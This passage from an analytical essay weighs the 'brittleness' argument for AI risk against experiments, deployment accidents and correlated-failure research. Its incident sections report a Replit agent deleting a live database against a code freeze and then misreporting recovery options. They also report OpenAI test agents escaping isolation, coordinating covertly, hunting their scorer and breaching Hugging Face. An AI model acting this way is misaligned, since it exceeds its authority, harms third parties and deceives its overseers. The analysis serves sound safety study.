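where *m* is the share of attempts that give the model's most common answer and *g* is the share that give the right answer. If a model is right eight times out of nine, *m* and *g* are equal and it scores 1, the maximum. If it gives the same wrong answer eight times out of nine and is otherwise right, it scores only 0.125. The formula has another odd consequence. A model that is right in six attempts out of ten and gives the same harmful answer in the other four also scores about 1, although its errors are identical.

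This alone can make error incoherence rise with model size. For example, a small model might always give the same wrong answer to 40 questions out of 100 and be right 80 per cent of the time on the other 60. In an average round of 100 questions, it departs from its usual answer 12 times and is wrong 52 times, so its error incoherence is 12/52, or 0.23. A larger model might always get 5 questions wrong in the same way and be right 90 per cent of the time on the other 95. It departs from its usual answer 9.5 times and is wrong 14.5 times, so its error incoherence is 0.66. That is nearly three times the small model's score, even though the larger model is more accurate and departs from its usual answer less often.

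Graham and colleagues reanalysed the original data with four other measures, including how often two attempts at a question disagree and how often a model misses a question it usually gets right. On the hardest fifth of MMLU, all four measures fell from the smallest to the largest model in every family, and the same was true on GPQA. These results are better evidence about steadiness than error incoherence is, and they suggest larger models are steadier. The criticism weakens the finding on reasoning length less, because accuracy fell as questions required more reasoning, and lower accuracy would usually reduce error incoherence.

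### An artificial optimiser

In another experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate an optimiser. The task was like finding the lowest point of a smooth, elongated bowl, but in four dimensions. A hand-written program moved downhill from 20,000 starting points in short steps of fixed length, and the networks learned to predict each step. Each network then took 2,048 steps on its own, so an early mistake affected every later step.

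The networks ranged from about 47,000 to 5 million parameters. The larger ones followed the correct path for longer and finished closer to the bottom. As size increased, bias fell much faster than variance, so error incoherence rose. The researchers concluded that models learn the right objective before they learn to pursue it reliably. If that held for advanced systems, it would favour the brittleness argument over the one about wrong objectives.

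The experiment gives only weak support for this. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that the small networks had no wrong goal. They got stuck far from the bottom because they lacked the ability to continue, and the measure recorded this as bias. Each network also always took the step it assigned the highest probability, so it would follow the same path every time from a given start. The variance in this experiment therefore comes from different starting points rather than repeated attempts, so it is a different quantity from the variance in the language-model tests.

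### The forecast of industrial accidents

Hägele and colleagues interpreted their results as evidence that "future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents" than the coherent pursuit of goals that nobody trained for. In their example, an AI intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. They still worry about systems that competently pursue a badly chosen training objective. They conclude that research on reward hacking becomes relatively more important.

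They also gave a theoretical reason for the forecast. A language model generates text step by step, and only a vanishingly small fraction of systems that evolve step by step optimise a fixed goal. The critical post quotes a reply, written by Claude Opus 4.5, that only a vanishingly small fraction of such systems produce grammatical English either. Language models do so because developers train them to, and developers are also working hard to make agents pursue long tasks to completion.

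One commenter gave a better argument for the forecast. A capable system with a wrong aim would usually find the best way to pursue it, so it would tend to fail in the same way each time. Inconsistent failures would therefore be some evidence against a wrong aim. The post's author replied that a system hiding its aims would look inconsistent and friendly while researchers were measuring it. Exam questions can't settle this disagreement, because they give a model little opportunity to pursue its own aims.

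One of the paper's researchers joined the discussion and accepted several of the criticisms, saying that the word "coherence" had caused a lot of confusion, that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise, and that some of the writing overstated the implications for superintelligence. The conference abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* still describes models as becoming more incoherent the longer they reason. The revised blog post instead describes their errors as becoming more incoherent, uses the term "error incoherence", and describes its relationship with model intelligence as inconsistent.

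With these corrections, the paper supports a modest part of the brittleness argument. On long tasks, the failures of 2025 models were often erratic, and larger models were not reliably less erratic. The paper doesn't show that erratic failures will be frequent in better models, or that any of them will be large. A model that is erratic most of the time would be obvious at every stage of development, as Sohl-Dickstein had hoped, but one that goes astray in one long task out of 10,000 would look steady in most tests.

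### Fine-tuned models that contradict themselves

Answers can vary for reasons other than malfunction. A perfect rock-paper-scissors player chooses at random, and a model may answer differently because a question is ambiguous or because it has no preference. To exclude such cases, Graham and colleagues wrote 175 short questions with high stakes or clear answers, such as whether someone who has had four beers may drive home. They asked each model every question 20 times. Another model then grouped the answers so that no one could sincerely hold answers from two different groups. They used the group sizes to calculate an effective number of positions, which is 1 if all the answers are compatible and 2 if they split evenly between two groups.

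Sixteen standard models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged about 1.06 positions. A version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on insecure code, following Betley and colleagues' recipe for emergent misalignment, averaged about 2.4. When asked to describe itself, it gave five incompatible identities across 20 answers. Another model, trained on data that hinted at Adolf Hitler's biography, was as likely to answer "Hitler" when the user asked "Who am I?" as when the user asked who the model was.

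Such a model expresses hostile aims on one attempt and is helpful on the next, so if it caused harm, it would be hard to tell whether a misaligned aim or a malfunction was responsible. The inconsistency may come from narrow training data. When Graham and colleagues mixed an equal amount of harmless data into two sets of politically slanted economics answers, the resulting models were as consistent as the original, although they tried this only a few times. Some of the contradictions may also reflect lost ability, because the insecure-code model scored 16 percentage points lower than GPT-4.1 on school mathematics.

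The low figure for standard models doesn't prove that they are coherent. The questions closely resemble those that developers train these models to answer well, and 20 attempts would usually miss a contradiction that appears once in a thousand attempts.

### Whether reliability kept pace with ability

These studies used questions and tests with clear answers, but an agent can also vary in how it does a task. Rabanser and colleagues therefore used twelve measures in four groups. They checked whether an agent succeeded or failed consistently across repeated runs, and they compared the actions it took, their order, and the time and money it spent. Their robustness tests included tools that timed out or returned errors.

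A third group of measures covers predictability, which is whether an agent's stated confidence matches its results. The main measure averages the squared difference between confidence and outcome, where success counts as 1 and failure as 0. An agent that fails when it is 90 per cent confident gets a penalty of 0.81, compared with 0.04 when it is 20 per cent confident. Predictability matters for premise 4 because a person can check the doubtful cases if the agent identifies them.

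Rabanser and colleagues calculated an agent's safety score by multiplying the share of tasks in which it broke a rule by the average severity of the violations, then subtracting the result from 1. They rated severity as 0.25 for low, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. An agent that commits medium-severity violations in 10 per cent of tasks therefore scores 0.95, the same as one that commits high-severity violations in 5 per cent. The second agent could be far more dangerous, because severity is capped at 1 however large the damage.

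Overall reliability lagged behind accuracy at all the leading developers, and Rabanser and colleagues say consistency and predictability most need research. Their measure of consistency treats success and failure alike, which avoids the problem with error incoherence. A model that is right nine times out of ten on every task scores 0.64, as does one that is wrong nine times out of ten. Error incoherence would be 1 for the first model and about 0.11 for the second, if the second always gave the same wrong answer when it failed.

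### The gap between 50 and 80 per cent

METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, measures a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, runs the model on the same tasks, and fits a curve relating the model's success rate to the time people took. The model's 50 per cent horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time, and its 80 per cent horizon is the length at which it succeeds 80 per cent of the time.

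The gap between a model's 50 per cent and 80 per cent time horizons gives some information about how failures arise. If an agent has the same small chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of work, its chance of completing a task of length *t* is ½ to the power *t*/*h*, where *h* is its 50 per cent horizon. Its 80 per cent horizon is then 0.32*h*. On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50 per cent horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, so its 80 per cent horizon should have been 93 minutes. METR measured 27 minutes. At a constant rate of mistakes, the model would fail about 6 per cent of 27-minute tasks, but it failed about 20 per cent.

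Random mistakes that accumulate at a steady rate therefore can't be the whole explanation. Perhaps the model can't do certain tasks, however short, but handles some long ones well. Those failures would be systematic, and running the task again would not help. Or perhaps the model often goes wrong at the start, for example by misreading the instructions, and is fairly unlikely to fail after that. METR's curve doesn't show which explanation is right, because it combines results from many tasks. An 80 per cent success rate could mean that the model succeeds at every task four times in five, or that it always succeeds at four-fifths of the tasks and always fails at the rest.

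Newer models have much longer horizons. METR (2026), in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, gives Claude Mythos Preview a 50 per cent horizon of at least 16 hours, but warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. If a model with a 50 per cent horizon of 16 hours made mistakes at a constant rate, its 80 per cent horizon would be about five hours. If the gap between its two horizons were proportionally the same as Opus 4.5's, its 80 per cent horizon would be about an hour and a half. The UK AI Security Institute (2026), in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, estimated that the 80 per cent horizon doubles about every 4.2 months, or grows roughly sevenfold in a year. Reliability is improving quickly by this measure, so the slow progress that Rabanser and colleagues found does not hold for every measure.

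An 80 per cent success rate is far too low for any task in which one failure would be a disaster. If a model made mistakes at a constant rate, a 50 per cent horizon of 16 hours would imply a 99.9 per cent horizon of about 83 seconds. If the gap between its 50 and 80 per cent horizons were like Opus 4.5's, the 99.9 per cent horizon would probably be shorter.

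## Records of failures in deployed systems

Experiments can show that a system is brittle, but premises 3 and 4 concern what people let a system do and whether they catch its mistakes. Accident records cover both, though they range in quality from federal investigations with second-by-second data to a customer's complaints on social media.

### The Uber test car

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's own data. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives this sequence, in which "other" means an unknown object:

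| Seconds before impact | Software's label for the woman | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and other | Alternately stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
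| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software used an object's label and earlier positions to predict its path, but it discarded those positions whenever the label changed. The woman was moving towards the car's lane the whole time, but with each new label the software lost the evidence of her movement and usually treated her as stationary. When a label lasted long enough, the software predicted that she would travel along the lane next to the car's, as a vehicle or bicycle normally would. It never labelled her a pedestrian. Uber's design made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk, although the company's operators told investigators that they routinely met such people.

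The software did not predict a collision until 1.2 seconds before impact, when avoiding it required harder braking than the design permitted. Uber was worried about false alarms, so it had designed the software to wait one second before braking in an emergency, which gave the software time to check the hazard or the operator time to take over. The software did not alert the operator during that second. It then sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown, and the car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph.

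The car could have stopped in time if the software had made a correct prediction 2.5 seconds before impact. Within the software's braking limits, a car travelling at 44 mph needs roughly 40 metres to stop, a distance it would otherwise cover in about two seconds.

This failure was almost automaton-like. Like the digger wasp, the software returned to the start of its routine whenever something changed. A person who couldn't tell whether the object was a car or a bicycle would still have noticed that it was heading into the lane. Uber's test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times by then without the company fixing the flaw.

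The mistake was fatal because nothing else stopped the car. The operator looked down for about five of the last six seconds, and her account was streaming a television show throughout the trip. At the same spot a few nights later, a police officer could see a stand-in for the pedestrian from 637 feet, almost ten seconds away at the car's speed. Uber had stopped putting a second person in its test cars some months earlier. It had also disabled Volvo's built-in emergency braking whenever its own software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo simulated 20 versions of the pedestrian's path, assuming perfect sensors. The emergency braking avoided her in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three.

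The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause, with Uber's poor management of safety as a contributing factor. Uber halted its road tests the day after the crash. When it resumed them nine months later, at no more than 25 mph, it had put a second person back in the car and re-enabled Volvo's automatic braking. Its software also now kept an object's earlier positions when it reclassified the object. In Uber's simulation of the crash, newer software began braking more than four seconds before the original impact.

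The accident passes the first test for a distinct risk, since nobody meant any harm and the software had no wrong aim. The remedies had nothing to do with aims either, but they were ordinary safety engineering, so poor engineering is as reasonable an explanation for the death as brittleness.

### The Epic sepsis model

A model can also perform badly for years without any single event that people would report as an accident. Sepsis occurs when the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, and early treatment saves lives. Epic, which makes software for hospital records, sells a model that repeatedly estimates each patient's risk of sepsis. The first version was a regression, a weighted combination of facts about the patient, and it used the same weights in every hospital.

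Epic developed this version on records from three health systems and reported scores of 0.76 to 0.83 on a standard measure of accuracy, the chance that the model rates a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it. Guessing would score 0.5. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues tested the model on about 38,000 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, where it scored 0.63. At an alert threshold within the range Epic recommended, the model missed two-thirds of the patients who had sepsis. It still raised alerts in 18 per cent of all stays, and only about one in eight alerted patients had sepsis.

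*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that results for the model's first version at other hospitals ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. Some of this spread may come from how the model was tested. Researchers define sepsis in different ways, and many judge the model by the highest score a patient received during the stay, even though doctors have to act on the scores as they arrive.

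It's hard to say how much harm the model did, because these tests measured accuracy, not deaths, and a missed alert hurts a patient only if the doctors and nurses miss the sepsis too. However, *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites research in which each hour's delay in treatment raised mortality by 4 per cent. False alerts also take up staff time and can teach staff to ignore the true ones.

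In November 2022 Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which learns from each hospital's records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested it on 227,091 hospital stays in four American health systems and found scores between 0.82 and 0.92. Results still varied considerably between institutions, and most alerts were false. The improvement after local training is consistent with distribution shift as a cause of the earlier problems, but Epic changed the type of model at the same time.

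This was weak performance rather than a sharp, sudden failure. The developer's figures did not reveal it, and hospitals often had no means of noticing it, since many install such tools without testing them on their own patients. As with MYCIN, the doctor remained in charge, which limited the damage.

### Waymo cars in a power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to roughly 30 per cent of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service, had programmed its cars to treat a dark signal as a junction where all drivers stop and take turns. A car could also send Waymo's staff a request to confirm that its choice was safe. Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) reports Waymo's claim that its cars successfully handled 7,000 dark signals that day. But the requests came in faster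 than staff could answer them, according to a Waymo statement quoted by Smart Cities Dive.

Delays in a queue of this kind can grow quickly once requests arrive faster than staff can answer them. Suppose the staff can answer ten requests a minute. If nine arrive each minute, cars rarely wait long. If twelve arrive, the queue grows by two every minute, and after an hour a new request has to wait twelve minutes. A car waiting in a junction also blocks the traffic behind it, including other driverless cars.

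The city's transport authority, SFCTA, counted over 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes. In at least 63 cases, someone had to retrieve a car by hand. At least three cars obstructed the emergency services, and one of them delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Waymo suspended its service that evening and told its cars to pull over and park so it could bring them back in groups. Mission Local (2025) reports that the fleet was back on the roads on Sunday afternoon. Waymo then announced a software update to give the cars more information about regional power cuts.

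Each car responded sensibly to a broken traffic light by stopping to ask for help, but this safeguard depends on other cars not needing help at the same time. The power cut caused a large part of the fleet to need help at once, making this a common-cause failure in which the safeguard itself was the weak component. Testing the cars individually would probably not have revealed the weakness. Better driving alone would not have prevented the failure either, because the bottleneck was the number of people available to answer requests.

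### Waymo's crash record

The same cars crash much less often than people do. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) describes a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body that insurers fund. From crash reports for 2021 to 2024, the researchers counted only crashes serious enough that an ordinary driver would probably have told the police. Waymo's cars were involved in 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68 per cent lower than that of human drivers in the same places. Their rate of crashes with injuries was 81 per cent lower.

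The institute's summary does not give a margin of error, but a rough one can be calculated from the counts. If 64 crashes is 68 per cent below the human rate, people would have had about 200 over the same distance. If crashes happen independently, a count of 64 is compatible with a true average of roughly 49 to 82, so the reduction is probably between 59 and 75 per cent. This range accounts for chance but not for errors in the researchers' judgement of which crashes people would have reported.

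The advantage also varied by city. Waymo's crash rate was 76 per cent lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 35 per cent lower in San Francisco and 4 per cent higher in Austin, although Waymo had driven relatively little in Austin.

Waymo's own research found similar results. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed study by the company, covered 56.7 million miles and compared eleven types of crash separately. Human Progress reports that injury crashes at intersections were 96 per cent less common than for human drivers, and those involving pedestrians 92 per cent less common. By March 2026 the distance had grown to more than 220 million miles. EVwire repeats Waymo's claim of 94 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries, or 45 fewer in total. Those figures imply that Waymo had about 3 such crashes and human drivers would have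 had about 48. Because 3 is such a small count, the reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 82 to 99 per cent.

Even this record is too short to estimate the death rate well. About 1.2 people die on American roads for every 100 million miles driven, so 220 million miles of average human driving would be expected to result in fewer than three deaths. The record is even less useful for estimating the rates of much rarer events.

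A system can contain brittle parts and still be safer than the people it replaces. Refusing to use Waymo's cars because of the power cut would probably make the roads more dangerous. But crash rates don't include the blocked ambulance, because a stalled car hasn't crashed. They also average over many ordinary days, when the cars' mistakes are mostly unrelated. In a power cut, many cars can stall at once for the same reason, which is less common among human drivers.

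### A coding agent that deleted a database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an application with Replit, a service in which an AI agent writes and runs the code. He had declared a code freeze and told the agent to change nothing without permission, but it deleted the live database. The AI Incident Database's *LLM-Driven Replit Agent Reportedly Executed Unauthorized Destructive Commands During Code Freeze* (2025) reproduces a press account in which Lemkin also accused the agent of inventing data and making false statements.

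The agent then told him that he could not restore the database. "It turns out Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work," he later wrote in a post that LatestLY reproduces. Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered the data manually and suspected the agent had either made up its answer or not known about the recovery options. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable. The company began automatically separating test databases from live ones, improved its recovery tools and added a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything.

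The immediate technical cause was that the agent had the power to delete live data, with no safeguard except an instruction not to. Why it ignored the instruction is much less clear. It may have lost track of the freeze during a long session, which would be brittleness, or it may have learned in training to finish tasks even when a user's restriction gets in the way, which would be a form of misalignment. Lemkin's and Masad's posts don't settle this, and an explanation from the agent wouldn't either, since it had just been wrong about whether Lemkin could restore the data.

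Replit's main remedy works in both cases, because an agent without access to the live database can't delete it, whatever the reason for its mistake. This weakens the argument for treating brittleness as a separate risk, which rests partly on the claim that brittleness needs different remedies. Limiting what a system can control seems to help against almost every kind of failure.

### Agents that broke into Hugging Face

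The most serious agent incident of July 2026 began while OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether agents can exploit a specified weakness in a piece of software. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and it meant to keep the agents isolated from the internet and from each other. The agents got around both barriers, and between 11 and 13 July they compromised parts of the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories.

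METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) explains why the agents took part in the attack. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its target programs can't be exploited through the specified weakness, which they did not intend. Agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat and discovered they could leave messages for one another. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack, hoping to find out how the program that scored them worked. METR found that agents recognised the attack was unethical and outside their assigned task, but joined because they thought it would help the group.

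Within hours of finding each other, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task. They didn't simply submit it, because they wrongly believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained improperly. OpenAI had installed no such check, so the agents could have received full marks without involving Hugging Face.

Despite that false belief, the agents pursued a high score competently and far beyond their authority, as in reward hacking. They divided up the work, shared their discoveries and kept going for days. Some gave up their own chance of passing to gather information for the rest. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes their actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". A Hugging Face employee, quoted by Fortune (2026), said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The two descriptions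 are compatible, because an agent can pursue an unintended aim without hostility.

Brittleness may partly explain what the agents on the message board did. Most of them had defective tasks, and they were a small minority of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI had launched. Perhaps the models behave well until a task turns out to be impossible, and then change abruptly. But the behaviour wasn't tied to one odd input. On 8 May, according to OpenAI, an agent with an impossible spreadsheet task tried to break out of its isolation to get files that it couldn't reach. Removing the defective tasks from ExploitGym would have removed one trigger for this behaviour, but not the models' tendency towards it.

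Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that people also missed several opportunities to intervene. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm about the agents' activity inside OpenAI's network. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run and saw no need to stop the run. On 4 July the agents' traffic knocked out the internal service they were using to communicate. Investigators found that agents had taken control of the service. OpenAI made repairs, and the tests resumed on 7 July. The leaders responsible for incident response had not understood why the agents' communication mattered.

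OpenAI next noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, six days after the intrusion ended. A large share of the agents had stopped simultaneously early on 12 July, for reasons METR could not determine, and Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. OpenAI's delay is direct evidence for premise 4, that people will not catch a failure in time, but the failure they missed was in the agents' aims. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company considered the incident as much a failure of alignment as of security.

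The evidence about the agents' motives is unusually detailed, but it has gaps. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI, which chose the period they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them, although some of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. METR warns that Sol may have described the agents too charitably, and METR could not rule out deliberate deception. It also did not examine how training had produced the behaviour. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation, including the root causes, could take weeks or months.

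In the same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations. How to classify these breaches depends on whether the models recognised that the targets were real. If a model mistook a real company for part of the exercise, it was carrying out its assignment on the wrong target, and the main fault lies with the people who set up the test, though a more careful model might have noticed. If the model recognised that the company was real and continued, it knowingly exceeded its authority, as OpenAI's agents did. Neither case would be a failure of ability in the ordinary sense, since breaking into a real organisation takes considerable skill.

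### What incident records leave out

Several organisations collect reports of AI failures, but the number of reports depends on what the press covers. Journalists are more likely to write about a deleted database with an angry owner than about a sepsis model that misses two-thirds of its cases, because the missed cases don't form a single event to report. The AI Incident Database's entry on Replit is based on a newspaper-style account of what Lemkin claimed, and other entries also depend on someone outside the company finding out about the failure.

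Entries can be wrong as well. *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an entry in a monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, describes "permanent data loss", although Lemkin got his data back. The entry's summary is labelled as AI-generated. Anyone using such entries to count cases of permanent data loss would include this one by mistake.

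A more basic problem is that the records omit how much people used the systems, which is needed to calculate a failure rate. Suppose reports of coding agents deleting data rise from 10 one year to 40 the next. The failure rate fell by 60 per cent if people used the agents ten times as much in the second year, but it doubled if usage only doubled.

American companies must report crashes involving their driverless cars, but these reports alone don't show how dangerous the cars are. Among the crashes that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety judged serious enough for a police report, 89 involved Waymo, 50 Cruise and 10 Zoox. Only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, so outsiders cannot tell whether the other companies' cars are more or less dangerous. Comparing the raw reports directly with police records would also be misleading, because the institute judged that only 22 per cent of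 the 736 crashes on public roads with the automation engaged were serious enough for an ordinary driver to report.

None of these records contains a global catastrophe, so they can't be used to estimate a rate directly. The largest losses from older kinds of automation, in financial trading, software updates and weapons, also fall far short of one. This absence is only weak reassurance, because by the formula for random testing, ten years without a catastrophe would be compatible with an annual chance as high as about 26 per cent. Even that limit assumes that future years resemble past ones, so it would no longer apply if people gave the systems control over more dangerous things.

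## How a local failure could spread

Premise 3 of the brittleness argument is that people will give AI systems tasks where one failure, or many at once, would be catastrophic. The Uber crash killed one person, and the Replit agent deleted one database. A failure like these could kill millions only if it happened in many places at once, set off a chain of other failures, or occurred in a system that controlled something as destructive as nuclear weapons.

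### Why backups fail together

The value of a backup depends on whether it fails independently of the system it backs up. Suppose an AI system's mistakes cause an accident only if they get past three checks, each of which misses 1 per cent of them. If the checks fail independently, one mistake in a million gets past all three. But suppose a tenth of each check's misses come from a flaw that all three share. That flaw alone lets through 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 of the mistakes, or one in a thousand.

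| Number of checks | All fail, if independent | All fail, if a tenth of failures are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 900 |
| 3 | 1 in 1 million | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 100 million | about 1 in 1,000 |

Once a system has two checks, adding more with the same flaw makes it almost no safer. An engineer gains more by making the checks different from each other, because cutting the fraction of failures they share from a tenth to a hundredth would make three checks about ten times safer. A shared trigger outside the checks does the same damage as a shared flaw, as when the San Francisco power cut stalled many of Waymo's cars at once.

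Checks can also fail together when they share no flaw. Suppose 2 per cent of cases are hard, and each of three checks misses half of the hard cases at random and none of the easy ones. Each check fails 1 per cent of the time, but all three miss one hard case in eight, which is one case in 400 overall. Buying the checks from separate suppliers wouldn't help, because the difficulty is in the cases. This is a particular concern with brittle systems, since an input unusual enough to make one system fail may well make the others fail too.

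### How often AI systems make the same mistake

Copies of one model tend to make the same errors, so adding more copies improves a forecast very little. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured a correlation of about 0.68 between the errors of agents that ran on the same model and answered the same questions. By the standard formula, *n* forecasters whose errors have correlation ρ are equivalent to *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent ones, so ten copies are equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters, and even an unlimited number to less than 1.5.

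Using different models helps, but less than one might hope. Much of the relevant research comes from software engineering, where an old idea is to have several teams write the same program and decide the output by vote. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this by having 27 programmers at two universities separately write a program that decides whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. The programs failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

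*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents from several companies. Forty-eight of the agents' programs passed an initial screening, and the researchers ran each on a million random inputs. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. Many of these shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification, which is how the hard cases in the example above would arise in practice.

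Voting still reduced failures. On average, a single program failed on 387 of the million inputs, and a majority vote among three failed on 131. If the programs had failed independently at that average rate, however, a majority of three would have been wrong less than once in a million inputs. The failures were also spread very unevenly, as more than two-thirds of the possible groups of three had none.

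In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues found a similar pattern with 12 models and 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, less than half the gain possible if the programs had failed independently. When one model had written all the programs, voting achieved under 30 per cent of the possible gain. The choice of models mattered much more than the choice of programming language or prompt.

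Language models also tend to make the same mistakes when they answer questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of hundreds of models on multiple-choice tests. In one set of results, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had chosen at random. In another set, they did so 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent at random. More accurate models chose the same wrong answer more often, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

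These percentages don't measure how often two models are wrong together. Suppose two models are each wrong on 10 per cent of questions and, when both are wrong, give the same answer 60 per cent of the time. They give the same wrong answer to 0.6 per cent of all questions if their errors are independent, and to 6 per cent if they are always wrong on the same questions.

Shared errors are a serious problem when one model checks another. Kim and colleagues found that models acting as judges overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because a judge marks a wrong answer as right if it would have given the same answer. This weakens a common response to premise 4, which is to have AI systems catch the failures that people miss.

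Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a way to predict which models will fail together. They took 38 models' answers to open-ended questions and ran a compression program on pairs of answers. Two texts that share patterns compress to a smaller file, whatever they mean. After correcting for which characters each model used, they compared the models' errors on ten separate benchmarks. Agreement on wrong answers exceeded chance by 0.167 for the pairs of models with the most similar patterns and by 0.086 for the least similar pairs, on a scale where 1 is the largest possible excess. Similarity of meaning by itself made practically no difference.

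A developer could use this method to choose a backup, but even the least similar models shared more errors than chance would produce. The result is also a correlation among existing models, so it doesn't prove that choosing dissimilar ones would halve the shared errors in a working system.

Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, cautions that whether models agree "too much" depends on what counts as independence and on which models and questions are compared. For example, if a question has one very tempting wrong answer, we should expect models to agree on it even if their developers have nothing in common. Someone who relies on a backup system can avoid part of this problem, because she only needs to know how often both systems fail on the same input. But she needs to know this for the inputs the systems will receive in use, and benchmark questions are a poor guide to those.

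### When everyone uses the same algorithm

Algorithmic monoculture occurs when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The usual worry is that they will all fail at once when conditions change, as a field of identical crops can. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that monoculture can also do harm when nothing unusual happens.

In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, two firms each hire one person from the same list of candidates. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use an algorithm that is more accurate than either firm. If both use the algorithm and it mistakenly ranks a weak candidate second, whichever firm chooses second will hire that candidate. That firm might have avoided the mistake if it had made its own ranking. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under two fairly natural conditions, there is always some algorithm that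 each firm would rationally prefer to its own judgement, even though both would hire better people on average if neither used it. The algorithm in the proof is only moderately more accurate than the firms, and the loss would disappear if it were nearly perfect.

Kim and colleagues simulated a job market with real CVs. When 20 firms each chose a language model at random to select the top quarter of applicants, about 20 per cent of applicants were rejected by every firm. If the firms had picked applicants at random, the figure would have been about 0.3 per cent. Some of this overlap is reasonable, because a poorly qualified applicant should do badly everywhere. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts a limit on the total loss in a related class of hiring markets and concludes that monoculture there does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare.

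Monoculture in hiring can be unfair and wasteful, but it won't kill millions of people. Premise 3 depends on whether monoculture occurs in systems where a simultaneous failure would be deadly, such as those that run power grids or weapons.

### Accidents in complex systems

A failure can also spread from one component to the next without any shared flaw. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems will occasionally have serious accidents however carefully people run them. These systems are complex, meaning that their parts interact in ways that nobody planned and operators can't easily see, so small faults can combine unexpectedly. They are also tightly coupled, meaning that each step leads quickly to the next with little slack, so trouble can grow before anyone understands it or has time to intervene.

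Perrow's best-known example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. The valve appeared closed on the control panel because the panel's light showed only whether the valve had received a command, not its position. Other instruments led the operators to think the reactor held too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted.

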